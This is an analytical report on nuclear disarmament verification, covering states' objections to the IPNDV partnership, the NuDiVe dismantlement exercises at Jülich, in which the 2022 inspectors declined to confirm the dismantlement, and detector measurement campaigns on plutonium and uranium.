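China and Russia approach the question from the perspective of states that inspectors would visit. China's foreign ministry made its case to the NPT's parties in April 2025 in *Give Full Play to the Role of the NPT in Promoting Peace* (2025). The paper describes effective verification as an important guarantee for the complete prohibition and thorough destruction of nuclear weapons, and adds that the "relevant parties" should negotiate and agree on the specific measures.

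The Government of China went further in its reply to the UN a month later, saying that verification measures "cannot be developed away from the specific treaties." It opposed any universal template and asked that a future expert group not create standard models "directly or in disguised form." It also said that discussing verification cannot replace disarmament, and that the countries with the largest arsenals bear primary responsibility for disarming.

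China does not explain what harm a template would do, but it may be worried about declarations. The partnership's 14-step model assumes one at every step, and China does not disclose how many nuclear weapons it has. If other states agreed beforehand that declarations were normal practice, China would enter a negotiation under pressure to make them. It would presumably prefer to get something in return for making them.

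Russia makes a similar argument about bargaining in its contribution to the Secretary-General's report, *Российский вклад в доклад Генсекретаря ООН 80-й сессии ГА ООН*. It argues that negotiators settle verification together with everything else in a treaty, so it is wrong to take out one element and negotiate it in advance with anyone who wants to take part. A state might, for instance, accept more intrusive inspections in exchange for deeper cuts by the other side, but it would lose that option if others had already fixed the inspections. Russia also notes that the UN's experts failed to agree in 2023 on whether anyone should develop verification technologies ahead of time. It concludes that preparing a verification toolbox now is premature and even counterproductive.

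In the British view, researchers should develop methods that states could use in any agreement and leave negotiators to choose among them. The United Nations report *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023), from a group whose members included Russian and Chinese officials, similarly states that it is not meant to prejudge future negotiations.

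The partnership's own experience partly supports both sides. Participants in the Utrecht exercise could not choose between measures in the abstract, which is close to what China and Russia argue. But some of the work would carry over, because inspectors will need seals that reveal tampering whether a treaty allows 500 warheads or none. Research can therefore prepare options before a negotiation, but choosing among them probably has to wait.

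Russia's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that useful verification methods depend on how a state designs, stores and transports its weapons, and most of that information is secret. A nuclear-armed state that works with outsiders must therefore either withhold the information, which makes the work an "imitation" of verification detached from reality, or risk leaks that would help other countries build weapons. Russia does not name the partnership, but the partnership fits its description of "separate international initiatives" whose schemes are purely hypothetical.

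In *IPNDV in the context of the upcoming NPT RevCon*, Bednarek (2020), then a programme officer at NTI, in effect responds to the concern about leaks. He wrote that the partnership's first five practical exercises and demonstrations had shown that states with and without nuclear weapons could plan and carry them out while respecting security and non-proliferation rules. The states managed this partly by not using real warheads, so the criticism that the exercises only imitate verification still applies. The exercises still have some value, because a rehearsal with a harmless object can reveal that a seal is faulty or that two teams interpret a rule differently, but it cannot show how a detector would respond to a particular country's warhead.

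China's conduct is also hard to reconcile with a strict version of its argument. China says in its reply that its scientists have actively researched disarmament verification and gained substantive experience with the methods and procedures, without a treaty to apply them to. It therefore seems to object mainly to models that other countries might expect it to adopt, and less to research itself.

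These arguments also conflict with those of the non-aligned critics. Russia thinks verification has to wait for a new agreement, whereas Egypt rejects the idea that disarmament needs new treaties, arguing that the nuclear-weapon states could act alone or under the NPT. China says disarmament should follow the principle of "undiminished security for all," but Cuba argues that using this principle to delay negotiations violates Article VI. A change in the partnership that satisfied one group of critics might leave the others just as dissatisfied.

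### Another forum or simpler methods

Some governments mainly object to who runs the research. The State Department and NTI chose whom to approach when they founded the partnership, so governments outside it have little say. India supports verification research but wants the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva, to supervise the UN's experts, because it considers the Conference's mandate, membership and rules suitable. China also prefers the Conference, which decides by consensus.

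A consensus rule protects each country from being outvoted, but it also lets any member block the work. In 1995, NPT parties called for the Conference to immediately begin negotiating a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and substantive negotiations have still not begun. The United Kingdom would rather have a UN group that reports its experts' opinions without needing consensus, and wants it to work alongside the partnership. Interest in a UN body dates back to at least 2017, when VERTIC, a London-based non-profit specialising in verification, published *Defining a group of scientific experts for disarmament verification* after holding two workshops on the idea.

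The United States, which co-founded the partnership, has become sceptical about adding forums. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), it said that it shared the goal of stronger verification but objected to the cost of the UN group. It also said that a lack of conferences and working groups was not holding up disarmament, and blamed China and Russia for failing to engage in meaningful arms control. Egypt would assign the blame differently but agrees that the main obstacle is political. If they are right, more research in any forum will do little to bring a treaty closer, although it may still make one easier to verify.

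Other critics want to simplify the technical problem. A working group of the ban treaty's parties reported in January 2025 that verification "should be kept as simple as possible" and need not give inspectors sensitive information about weapons. A volume edited by the researcher Pavel Podvig, listed among his *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, treats disarmament under the ban treaty as a cooperative process. Niemeyer partly agrees, since one of her ten lessons is that the partners should pay more attention to methods that don't use radiation measurements or information barriers.

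### Questions of fact behind the dispute

Part of this disagreement concerns what the nuclear-weapon states owe the rest of the world under Article VI, which research on verification cannot settle. But the views also depend on answers to five factual questions:

- Do the inspection procedures work when the host keeps its secrets? If they do, Russia is wrong that outsiders must choose between leaks and a pointless imitation.
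- Are existing instruments good enough? Egypt thinks that the necessary means exist, while the United Kingdom sees gaps that justify more research.
- Does anyone need to measure warheads at all? If inspectors can rely on controls over nuclear material and searches for hidden weapons, the partners have spent much of their effort on a problem that states could avoid.
- Does the absence of some states matter? Methods that Russia and China had no part in developing may be of little use in a treaty that needs their consent.
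- Has technical work done before a treaty ever led to one? Browne's case is much stronger if it has, whereas China and Russia would expect the useful work to have happened during negotiations.

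## Can inspectors confirm a dismantlement without learning weapon secrets?

The partners came closest to testing this in two exercises called NuDiVe (Nuclear Disarmament Verification), which Germany and France organised at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, in September 2019 and April 2022. In each exercise, one team pretended to dismantle a warhead behind a closed door while a team of inspectors tried to confirm that no plutonium had gone missing. The inspectors in 2022 concluded that they could not confirm this.

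### Urania, 2019

The first exercise ran from 23 to 27 September 2019. One team played the inspectors, another played the hosts from a fictional nuclear-armed state called Urania, and a third evaluated the exercise. Jakeem (2020), in *Towards Nuclear Disarmament with Monitoring and Verification*, counted 22 participants from 11 countries. Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise* gives about 30 experts from 13 countries for the same event. Its list includes the organisers, Germany and France, which the smaller count probably leaves out.

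The exercise covered only step 8 of the 14-step model, the dismantlement itself, and the checks just before and after it. In *IPNDV Prepares for Nuclear Disarmament Verification Exercises*, Alexandre Quinet of the French armed forces ministry told Kindler that this step was chosen because it involves a conflict between proof and secrecy and because no earlier international exercise had explored it. He added that the teams would simulate the inspection around the dismantlement, but not the physical work of dismantling a warhead. The French team's task was to say what a state with nuclear weapons would really allow.

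Before NuDiVe, British and Norwegian experts rehearsed a managed access visit in Norway in June 2009, then held a smaller exercise on how a host's security measures affect an inspection (UK-Norway Initiative [UKNI], 2012). NuDiVe involved many more countries and focused on whether any nuclear material had gone missing.

The organisers wrote procedures detailed enough to cover single exchanges between a host and an inspector, and tested them in a dry run in June 2019. Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification* that the exercise had shown that multilateral verification "is possible" when states with and without nuclear weapons take part. However, the evaluators thought the inspectors spent too much effort placing and checking seals, and asked for more flexible procedures.

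### What changed for 2022

For the second exercise, the organisers kept the same building and basic plan but added equipment and tried to follow the evaluators' advice. Their own report, Universität Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, describes the main changes.

| | September 2019 | April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional state | Urania | Ipindovia |
| Stage of the treaty | One of the first inspections | A later inspection, with cameras, portal monitor and some seals already in place |
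| Search for hidden gamma sources | A host passes a handheld detector over walls and floor | A camera produces an image of any gamma source in the room |
| Recognising the warhead | No template | A template measured earlier |
| Instructions | Detailed procedures | Revised procedures, a flow chart and a checklist |
| Preparation | Several team meetings in person | No team meetings in person because of Covid-19 |

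In the 2022 scenario, Ipindovia had 1,000 warheads, 900 of them deployed, and had promised to go down to 500. The inspectors had to verify the dismantlement of one warhead.

Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Focus on nuclear disarmament* (2022) reports that 24 experts from the United States, France and nine states without nuclear weapons took part. Six were inspectors. Technicians from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency and Germany's radiation protection office ran the more complicated instruments and formally belonged to the host team. Four evaluators, from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden, watched both sides. The organisers put inspectors and hosts in different hotels and restricted private contact between them, although the teams ate lunch at separate tables in the same cafeteria.

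The inspection took place in three rooms along a corridor, inside an area where the centre handles radioactive material. The hosts dismantled the warhead in one room and measured containers in another. The third, an equipment room, held the terminal for the five surveillance cameras and the sealed boxes in which the teams kept their instruments. A portal monitor stood in the corridor. Its two columns of detectors raise an alarm when radioactive material passes between them.

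For security reasons, the inspectors could not carry out the checks themselves, so they told the hosts what to do and watched. The inspectors also wore full protective suits, which the hosts cut off at the exit so that nobody could take radioactive dust away for analysis.

Instead of plutonium, the organisers used a surrogate source containing californium-252, which emits neutrons, and barium-133, which emits gamma rays. The source mimicked roughly 50 grams of plutonium, a tenth of the minimum that participants in the 2017 walkthrough had required of a warhead. The organisers reused it from 2019 and described it as slightly weaker, but californium-252 has a half-life of about 2.6 years, so the source's neutron output must have fallen by nearly half.

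### One dismantlement, from Wednesday to Friday

The participants trained on Monday 4 April and Tuesday morning. On Tuesday afternoon, the teams negotiated an inspection plan and two inspectors made a short visit to the rooms.

On Wednesday the inspectors checked the seals left from the supposed earlier inspection, tested the portal monitor and cameras, and had the hosts put new seals on openings in the dismantlement room. The new seals should reveal if a host passes plutonium out through a duct or hatch during dismantlement. This work took all day, and the inspectors had hoped to do more.

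On Thursday morning the teams searched the room for radioactive material with neutron detectors and the new gamma camera. A host might have hidden some there beforehand, such as inferior material to hand over in place of the warhead's plutonium. The inspectors also needed to know that the room was clean at the start so that they could interpret a second search at the end. To check that the camera worked, the inspectors could ask the hosts to point it at a sealed test source.

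The warhead then arrived in its closed container. Its explosives had supposedly been removed already, because the Jülich building was unsuitable for handling them. In the measuring room, a Sandia instrument called the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) compared the container's radiation with a template recorded at an earlier stage. This check should catch a host who has swapped the warhead for a dummy on the way. But if the dummy was already in the container when the inspectors recorded the template, the two will still match. Sandia designed TRIS to verify that an object is a warhead, but the teams at Jülich used it only to verify that the object was still the same one.

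The hosts moved the container into the dismantlement room, and the inspectors left. From then on, they relied on controlling the boundary. Anyone who walked out with plutonium in a pocket or toolbox should have set off the portal monitor, which could detect 50 grams unless it was heavily shielded.

After the notional dismantlement, the hosts had to bring out three containers: the empty warhead container, one with the nuclear material, and one with other components. They put adhesive seals on the empty container and the one with other components, then took both through the portal monitor, which did not sound an alarm. An alarm would have meant that plutonium was leaving in a container that should not hold any. In a real inspection, the teams would also have measured these two containers separately, but the exercise left that out.

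The hosts were to fit the container of nuclear material with an electronic seal of a kind the IAEA uses at civilian nuclear facilities. The seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre around the container and records the time of any interruption, so it should reveal whether anyone later opens the container to take material out. The procedures required the hosts to apply the seal in the dismantlement room before they moved any container. Instead, they moved at least one container first and applied the seal outside that room. They then measured the sealed container with TRIS to make a new template for later inspections and took it out of the building.

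On Friday the teams searched the dismantlement room again with the detectors and gamma camera, and checked some of the seals. This should catch a host who leaves plutonium behind and comes back for it after the inspectors leave. The hosts recorded no problems that day.

The inspectors also needed to check that the hosts had not altered photographs and video while holding them. A computer in the controlled area calculated a hash for each set of files, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the data. An inspector telephoned the code to the office, where colleagues could recalculate it from the files they later received and see whether the two matched. However, the inspectors turned out to need footage that a camera had never recorded, and the hash could not help with that.

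### The container in the equipment room

The hosts thought that only one laptop could operate the electronic seal and that the laptop had to stay connected to the cameras in the equipment room, so they proposed taking the unsealed container there. The only inspector present agreed without asking the team leader. Nobody had searched the equipment room for nuclear material or sealed its openings, because no nuclear material was supposed to go there.

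The two teams' reports, in Universität Hamburg's *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, differ on what followed. The hosts wrote that one or two inspectors always had the container in sight, including during the move. After reviewing the video, the inspectors wrote that the container had stood alone for a while as their colleague talked with several hosts in the corridor. A host came in, rummaged in a box and left. Later he leaned over the unsealed container while the inspector was busy with the seal.

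A second inspector eventually arrived, sent the extra hosts out and had the first inspector replaced. Then the only camera with a view of the container froze and went blank. The inspectors put the gap at about 20 minutes, but the organisers' summary says "a few minutes" and describes a single camera covering the room. By the time anyone noticed, the container had left the building on its cart. Someone might have attached some of the material to the cart, but the inspectors could no longer ask to have it measured separately.

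Two inspectors were watching the container when the camera failed, but their own team did not consider this observation sufficient because the inspectors might have been distracted, coerced or bribed.

The seal was also in doubt because, according to the evaluators, the laptop that controlled it belonged to a host employee and no inspector had checked it. That laptop failed while connected to the seal. The hosts fetched a second unchecked laptop, which showed only that the seal had closed. If the first laptop had put malicious software on the seal, the second might have displayed a false result. The organisers treated this partly as a staging mistake, since they had forgotten to declare the replacement authenticated, but they acknowledged that a real inspection could not have recovered from it.

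On Friday the inspectors reported that they could not be confident that nobody had diverted the nuclear material. The hosts replied that no diversion could have happened under the circumstances and hoped the treaty's governing body would overrule the finding. Under a real treaty, the dispute would probably have moved from technicians to governments, which would have had to decide it from incomplete video and conflicting testimony.

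### The evaluators' findings

The evaluators blamed much of the failure on poor preparation. Before the 2019 exercise, the players had met several times alongside the partnership's meetings, and some ran through the documents together the day before. The pandemic prevented most of this in 2022, and travel rules kept changing who could attend. Four of the six inspectors had little or no experience of verification. The organisers had expected everyone to study the procedures at home, and the new checklist was useful only to people who had done so.

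The checklist also caused an argument because it sometimes allowed one inspector for a task where the detailed procedures allowed two. The hosts held to the lower number for security reasons, although at one point six of them surrounded a single inspector. Inspectors were overheating and becoming dizzy in their suits, so they insisted on a second person. The teams settled on a "floating" inspector who could look after colleagues and give an opinion but not do verification work. According to the evaluators, no real inspectorate would send in one person alone.

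They also found that hosts and inspectors in the controlled area had made decisions without telling their leaders. They recommended that players follow procedure more strictly and that a controller be able to step in when they didn't. This was nearly the opposite of the advice from 2019. The organisers agreed that a controller could have prevented some of the incidents and that the inspection might then have been "a full success". But a real inspection has no controller, so if a controller stops players from making a mistake, the exercise shows less about whether real teams would avoid it.

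The evaluators' most serious technical warning was about the custody of TRIS. The machine had nearly shaken apart in transit, and Sandia's technicians had to reassemble it. The inspectors did not watch it continuously during the exercise. The evaluators warned that if a host could tamper with a machine that inspectors use to recognise warheads, "all future disarmament could be fake". They considered this far worse than losing track of the material from one warhead.

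The evaluators nevertheless considered the partnership's inspection concepts sound, though in need of polishing. The failures fit this judgment fairly well, since the teams knew that the container should be sealed before it moved, and the inspectors recognised afterwards that the missing seal mattered. With more practice and a spare laptop that both sides had checked, the teams would probably have avoided the worst failures. The exercise did not address whether an inspection that follows the procedures perfectly would detect cheating.

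The evaluators had much less to report on the protection of secrets. They observed that the procedures included managed access and that the hosts handled the protective clothing well. Two incidents suggest that the hosts were not very strict about protecting information. When the inspectors asked for the gamma camera's image file, which the data procedure did not cover, the hosts agreed and improvised a way to transfer it. They also let the inspectors supply their own storage device, connected it to a terminal in the controlled area and returned it with files on it. The organisers called this a serious breach because nobody knew what was on the device. In a weapons facility, such a device could carry software that copies more than the agreed files.

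The Jülich exercise showed that inspectors can work under restrictions designed to protect weapon secrets. It did not test how well the restrictions protect them, because the building contained no such secrets.

Secrecy also slowed the work. The inspectors sealed every opening they could find, partly because nobody had told them how large the nuclear component was or whether it would fit through an air hose. The evaluators recommended briefing inspectors on the object's general characteristics. This is easy to do for a fictional warhead, but a real host may well classify the dimensions, and inspectors would then still have to seal every opening.

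### Transport, storage and larger numbers

Other exercises covered more of a warhead's path, but mostly on paper. The Utrecht exercise took place in the week of 17 June 2019, three months before the first NuDiVe. According to NTI, the meeting drew more than 80 experts from 20 countries. Participants talked through all 14 steps but could not choose between measures without knowing the treaty's terms. NuDiVe's organisers avoided this problem by writing the treaty themselves.

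Hiroshima for Global Peace reported that more than 40 experts from 13 countries spent four days online in June 2021 simulating the removal of a warhead from a mobile missile and its transfer to storage. The partners held a tabletop exercise on the next stages, transport and long-term storage, in Brussels from 27 to 29 June 2022. More than 50 people from 19 countries took part, again playing hosts and inspectors of a fictional state. NTI (2022) described substantial conversations about procedures and technologies but listed no findings. The lasting products it mentioned were three Canadian-funded animated films showing the checks before transport, on arrival and in storage.

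Talking through a step is an inexpensive way to find gaps in a plan, and the partners could hardly have hired a convoy to test every idea. But the decisive problems at Jülich involved a laptop, a camera and one inspector's hasty agreement. In a discussion, participants would probably have assumed that the equipment worked and that the inspector would follow the rules.

### Did anyone try to cheat?

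After the NPT's review conference in August 2022, NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* presented both NuDiVe exercises as successes. It concluded they had shown that states with and without nuclear weapons can work together on a disarmament process with credible verification measures. It did not mention that the inspectors in the April exercise had declined to confirm the dismantlement. The organisers deserve credit for publishing that result in full, along with both teams' criticisms of each other.

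Niemeyer and colleagues were right in 2020 if "possible" means that experts from 11 countries can write joint procedures, agree on equipment and carry out an inspection in a restricted area. The second exercise strengthens the case in one respect, because an inspection team is useful only if it is willing to refuse confirmation. The inspectors stood by their verdict even though it surprised the hosts and disappointed the organisers.

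But "possible" could also mean that inspectors would notice if a host kept some plutonium, and the evidence for that is very thin. In 2022 the organisers wanted a professional and adversarial setting, and the hosts did resist some requests. But neither the organisers nor the evaluators describe a planned diversion, and both teams' reports treat the wrong room as a mistake, so it seems nobody was assigned to divert anything.

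The problem is easier to see with a little probability. A clean inspection report should change an outsider's opinion of the host according to this rule:

odds of honesty after the report = odds before × (chance that an honest host gets a clean report ÷ chance that a cheat gets one)

Suppose, for illustration, that honest hosts get a clean report 90% of the time. If cheating hosts get one only 10% of the time, a clean report multiplies the odds that the host is honest by nine. If they get one 80% of the time, it multiplies those odds by only 1.125, so the inspection is nearly useless. An exercise with an honest host provides evidence only about the 90% figure, so even a long run of successful NuDiVe exercises would not distinguish the useful inspection from the nearly useless one.

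The 2022 result bears on the same number and is discouraging, although a single badly prepared inspection is weak evidence. An apparently honest host failed to get a clean report. If this happened often, governments would take refusals less seriously too, because they would get used to blaming them on clumsiness. A host who wanted to steal plutonium could then deliberately do roughly what happened by accident at Jülich, sending the container to the wrong room, crowding the inspector, letting a camera fail and apologising afterwards. The inspectors were right to withhold confirmation, but they had no way to tell whether the mistakes were deliberate.

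The surrogate source also left gaps in the test. It was strong enough to set off the portal monitor, and the evaluators judged that the portal and handheld detectors worked well. But the organisers do not describe any attempt to smuggle out a smaller amount or to shield the source, as a thief presumably would. The test also could not show how detectors respond to plutonium inside a real weapon.

Russia's criticism that outsiders can only imitate verification is too broad, because inspectors of a real warhead could face the same problems with equipment, training and communication. But for now the criticism holds on the central question of whether a host can keep its secrets and still be unable to cheat.

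The partners have mostly rehearsed with friendly hosts, and at the 2022 review conference they said they would like to try verification in hostile environments. Elaine Kanasewich, who played on the host team and also led an inspection team, said there that successful verification needs a high degree of trust. Exercises should also test how much confidence an inspection can provide when trust is low.

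A digital version of NuDiVe may offer a cheaper way to find out. *Disarmament inspections in virtual reality* (Hebel, Kuhr and colleagues, 2022), from the University of Hamburg, describes one in which up to 16 people can take part, in one place or over the internet, with seals, cameras and portal monitors. The software simulates how gamma and neutron detectors react to radioactive sources, including concealed ones. Organisers could therefore hide plutonium in some runs but not others, without telling the inspectors which, and count how often the inspectors found it. Fifty such runs would give a rough estimate of both numbers in the rule above, at least for simulated detectors and participants with nothing at stake.

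## Can existing instruments tell what is in the container?

At Jülich, a californium and barium source took the place of the plutonium. To see how instruments respond to the real material, the partners sent teams to the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre (SCK CEN) in Mol in September 2019 and September 2023. The first campaign used plutonium in reactor fuel. The second, called BeCamp2, added uranium-235, and the teams were not told what they were measuring.

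### What the detectors measure

Plutonium and uranium emit neutrons and gamma rays (very high-energy light), which can pass through the wall of a closed container. Each isotope (a variety of an element with a particular number of neutrons) emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so a gamma spectrometer, which measures these energies, can identify the isotope. *Verification of the content, isotopic composition and age of plutonium*, a study of sealed neutron sources, used five gamma energies of plutonium-239 between 129 and 413 kiloelectronvolts (keV).

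The isotope mix helps to distinguish weapon plutonium from civilian plutonium. A reactor turns uranium into plutonium-239, and the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of this becomes plutonium-240. Weapon designers want little plutonium-240 because its stray neutrons can start the chain reaction too early. Weapon plutonium is therefore over 90% plutonium-239, while plutonium from spent power-reactor fuel is often below 60%. If inspectors found civilian plutonium in a supposed warhead, they would suspect that the host had put it in the container and kept the weapon. To measure the mix, a spectrometer has to separate gamma rays of nearly the same energy, such as those from plutonium-239 at about 646 keV and plutonium-240 at about 642 keV.

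Plutonium-240 and plutonium's other even-numbered isotopes sometimes split spontaneously and release two or three neutrons at once. A neutron coincidence counter picks out neutrons that arrive almost together, so it can largely ignore background neutrons, which mostly arrive singly. *WM3500 Curved Passive Neutron Slab Counters*, a product page from the manufacturer Mirion, explains that such a device can give either a quantity or a pass-or-fail result.

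However, the counter responds mainly to plutonium-240, which is a small part of weapon plutonium. Suppose it registers as many pairs as 30 grams of plutonium-240 would produce. If plutonium-240 makes up 6% of the plutonium, the container holds 500 grams of plutonium, the minimum the walkthrough participants set for a warhead in 2017. If it makes up 24%, the container holds only 125 grams. Inspectors who want to know the mass therefore also need a gamma measurement.

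Shielding can defeat either method. About 3 millimetres of lead stop half the gamma rays at 400 keV, and 3 centimetres let through less than a thousandth. Shielding also lengthens measurements, because precision depends on the number of rays counted. A detector needs roughly 10,000 counts for an uncertainty of 1%. If that took one minute with a bare source, it would take more than 16 hours behind 3 centimetres of lead. Neutrons pass through lead fairly easily, but plastic and other hydrogen-rich materials slow them down, and boron or cadmium can then absorb them. A cheat could layer both kinds of shielding, although the container would become bulky and heavy.

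Highly enriched uranium is harder to detect than plutonium because it emits very few neutrons and its main gamma ray, at 186 keV, is easier to block.

### Known fuel, 2019

The two campaigns are easy to confuse because ten teams took part in each. The published figures of up to 14% plutonium by weight and up to 93% plutonium-239 are for the 2019 campaign (IPNDV 2021). IPNDV's earlier report, *Technology Exercise to Investigate Performance of Measurement Methods* (2020), dates that campaign's measurements to 9–26 September, so they overlapped with the first NuDiVe exercise.

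The teams measured mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium oxide and uranium oxide, that had never been in a reactor. Its composition was well known because scientists had already used it to check computer models of neutron behaviour. The teams could choose how much fuel to measure and whether to put shielding in front of it. They were therefore comparing instruments under known conditions, with nobody trying to deceive them.

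Borella, Rossa and colleagues (2021), in *A Measurement Campaign In Support Of Technologies For Disarmament Verification*, reported on three of the instruments:

- a low-energy germanium detector, which separates close gamma energies well but has to be cooled
- a cadmium zinc telluride detector, which is small and works at room temperature but blurs neighbouring energies more
- slab counters filled with helium-3, a gas that captures neutrons

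Germanium is generally the best of the three for judging the isotope mix. Only the slab counters were suited to estimating mass from paired neutrons, and their results were mixed. According to *Neutron coincidence counters for disarmament verification* (2023), the standard calculation, called the point model because it treats the sample as a single point, gave masses that were 15% too low on average. The researchers at SCK CEN then corrected the estimates by simulating the fuel, the detector and the room. The corrected estimates were typically a few percent too high, though some were much further off.

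A 15% error would often be harmless in a test of whether a container holds more than 500 grams of plutonium. A component with several kilograms would still pass, but one with 550 grams, measured 15% low, would appear to contain about 468 grams and fail. The error would matter more if inspectors were checking whether any plutonium had gone missing, since 15% of a 4-kilogram component is 600 grams. It would cancel out if it were the same before and after dismantlement, but dismantlement changes the plutonium's shape and surroundings, which affects the error.

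The researchers could correct their estimates because they knew what the sample looked like. A host would probably refuse to tell inspectors the shape of a weapon component, so the inspectors could not build an equally good simulation.

### Why fuel is a poor substitute for a warhead

The fuel in Mol closely resembled a weapon in one respect, because its plutonium was weapon-grade, with 93% plutonium-239. The fuel also contained an unusually high share of plutonium, up to 14%. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) gives 5% as typical for MOX made from weapon plutonium. Even so, the teams would have needed about 3.6 kilograms of the richest fuel to put 500 grams of plutonium in front of a detector, whereas a weapon component is compact and made mostly of plutonium metal.

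Plutonium metal absorbs its own radiation, so only gamma rays from the outer few millimetres escape. These rays are still enough to estimate the isotope mix with a spectrometer, so the 2019 work on isotopes should apply fairly well to metal. But a hollow shell and a solid ball may produce very similar readings, so the strength of the signal is a poor measure of the mass.

The neutron results apply less well to warheads. In oxide fuel, alpha particles from the plutonium strike oxygen and knock out extra neutrons, which hardly happens in metal. A compact piece of metal multiplies neutrons more, because each one is more likely to split another nucleus before it escapes. The SCK CEN researchers found that the extra neutrons from oxygen matter when multiplication is significant. In an intact warhead, the high explosive also slows the neutrons and delays their escape, so neutrons from one fission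 no longer arrive together, which violates an assumption of the point model. Inspectors therefore cannot assume that a 15% error for fuel also applies to a complete warhead.

AWE, which builds British warheads, reached a similar conclusion in an older study. It found that radiation measurements are less accurate for more complex warhead designs, such as those with two stages. AWE thought such measurements were unlikely to be enough to authenticate a warhead under a global treaty covering many designs, though they could support a judgment based on several kinds of evidence.

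Simulations may partly fill this gap. In *Benchmarking Monte Carlo Simulations In The Context Of Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Kreutle, Borella and colleagues modelled the 2019 measurements, in which the fuel varied in amount, isotope mix and shielding. If a model reproduces measurements of fuel, there is more reason to trust its predictions of what a detector would register near a warhead, which most of the partners' scientists will never be allowed to measure. Someone with access to a real warhead would still need to check those predictions.

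### Unknown items, 2023

BeCamp2, held from 11 to 29 September 2023, was closer to an inspection because the ten teams measured items without knowing what was in them. Some items contained plutonium or uranium-235, with various shielding materials. The teams used their measurements to answer a questionnaire, saying, for example, whether an item was free of nuclear material usable in a weapon and whether it belonged to the same class as a reference item. *Results of the BeCamp2 Measurement Campaign* (2025) discusses the answers for each item and overall, including which answers count as correct and what the available technologies could not establish.

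These questions suit disarmament better than an estimate of mass. An inspector who compares an item with a template does not need to know how the warhead is built. The comparison can also work when the mass calculation is wrong, as long as the detector responds the same way each time.

Schumann, Baron and colleagues (2025), a German team, tested this approach with two neutron counters. They concluded in *AGA 6* that neutron measurements are valuable for checking an item against a template but need support from another method, such as gamma spectrometry. Different combinations of plutonium, isotope mix and shielding can produce similar neutron counts. Their institute is also looking for a replacement for helium-3, which is scarce worldwide. Schumann's colleagues have tested a sodium iodide crystal with added lithium-6 that detects both gamma rays and neutrons, so a single device might eventually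 perform both measurements.

Blind tests of this kind are better evidence than the 2019 comparison because a team can give a wrong answer. But the organisers in Mol chose a limited set of items, and a state with a weapons laboratory could put far more effort into building a fake. Experts disagree about how well such a fake could work. *How do we know that there is no cheating in nuclear disarmament?*, from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, describes a study by Christopher Fichtlscherer and Moritz Kütt that uses theoretical models of warheads to examine which hoax objects might imitate their gamma radiation.

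### Muons and neutron beams

The partners also looked at methods that depend less on the radiation a warhead gives off. Besides the campaign in Mol, NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report* lists two technology demonstrations from 2018 and 2019. One, by the Dutch research organisation TNO, dealt with explosives. In the other, Canadian Nuclear Laboratories used muons to look for nuclear material in a container.

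Muons are particles that form when cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere. They pass through thick shielding, but heavy elements deflect them strongly (Jonkmans, Anghel and colleagues, 2012, *Nuclear Waste Imaging and Spent Fuel Verification by Muon Tomography*). Detectors on either side of a container record each muon's path before and after it passes through, and a computer can work out from many such paths where dense, heavy material lies. The method needs no radiation source, but it is slow because only about one muon per minute crosses each square centimetre at sea level, and inspectors cannot increase the supply.

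The Canadian team built a simple cube-shaped model of a warhead and measured it with muons, neutrons and gamma rays. *Canadian Technology Demonstration Of The Passive Techniques* (Bentoumi, Pérez-Loureiro and colleagues, 2021) reports that muons could reveal a dense core behind lead but could not identify the metal, so a cheat could replace the plutonium with tungsten. Simple neutron and gamma counts could show that something radioactive was present, but not that it was a warhead's core. The team recommended using all three methods together, which would require a cheat to use an object with both the right density and the right radiation.

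Kamaev, Dunn and colleagues in Canada have since made muon imaging somewhat better at telling materials apart. They also measured each muon's momentum, which affects how far it is deflected, and this let them distinguish lead from uranium oxide for the first time with their detector. But a sharper image would also reveal more about the shape of a warhead's core, so this method would need an information barrier too.

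Active neutron interrogation may be more useful for uranium. Inspectors send neutrons into the container, and any uranium-235 or plutonium inside splits and emits recognisable radiation. In autumn 2024 experiments, the method detected and identified several mock warheads that researchers built to represent difficult cases of cheating, according to Canadian Nuclear Laboratories' *Researchers identify detection technique with potential to stop malicious parties from ‘cheating’* (2025). The announcement gives no error rates or measurement times, and the core it pictures was made of surrogate material.

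In these tests, the imagined cheat claimed to have removed nuclear material that was still there. The method seems well suited to that case because a host may have good safety reasons for refusing to let inspectors fire neutrons at a warhead, but much weaker ones for a container it has declared empty.

### What is ready, and the problem of explosives

The partnership's technology group began its own assessment in early 2016, when seven countries gave briefings on 13 technologies. NTI's *IPNDV Working Group Meetings Report* says the group then started a matrix of technologies that could support dismantlement without revealing secrets. By 2017 it had recorded the main limitations of each. It considered chain-of-custody tools the most mature, but IPNDV cautioned that all the options still needed validation in practical situations. Some of that work has now taken place:

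| Task | Assessment in 2017 | Later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Track a sealed container | Established tools exist | Used at Jülich, with failures of equipment and procedure |
| Detect plutonium | Several options | Measurements of real plutonium in 2019 and 2023 |
| Detect uranium | Less confidence than for plutonium | Uranium-235 in BeCamp2; Canadian work on neutron beams |
| Detect explosives | Possible, but with limited sensitivity | Dutch demonstration in 2019 |

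These tests support Egypt's claim that the means of verification exist, if the task is to recognise plutonium in an accessible container. They also support the British view that gaps remain, especially for complete warheads and shielded uranium.

Explosives are hard to detect because they are not radioactive. Inspectors have to make them produce a signal that can pass through the container. Fast neutrons can do this by causing carbon, nitrogen and oxygen to emit gamma rays of known energies. Many explosives are rich in nitrogen and oxygen, but plastics and packing materials contain some of the same elements, so it is hard to tell how much of the signal comes from the explosive.

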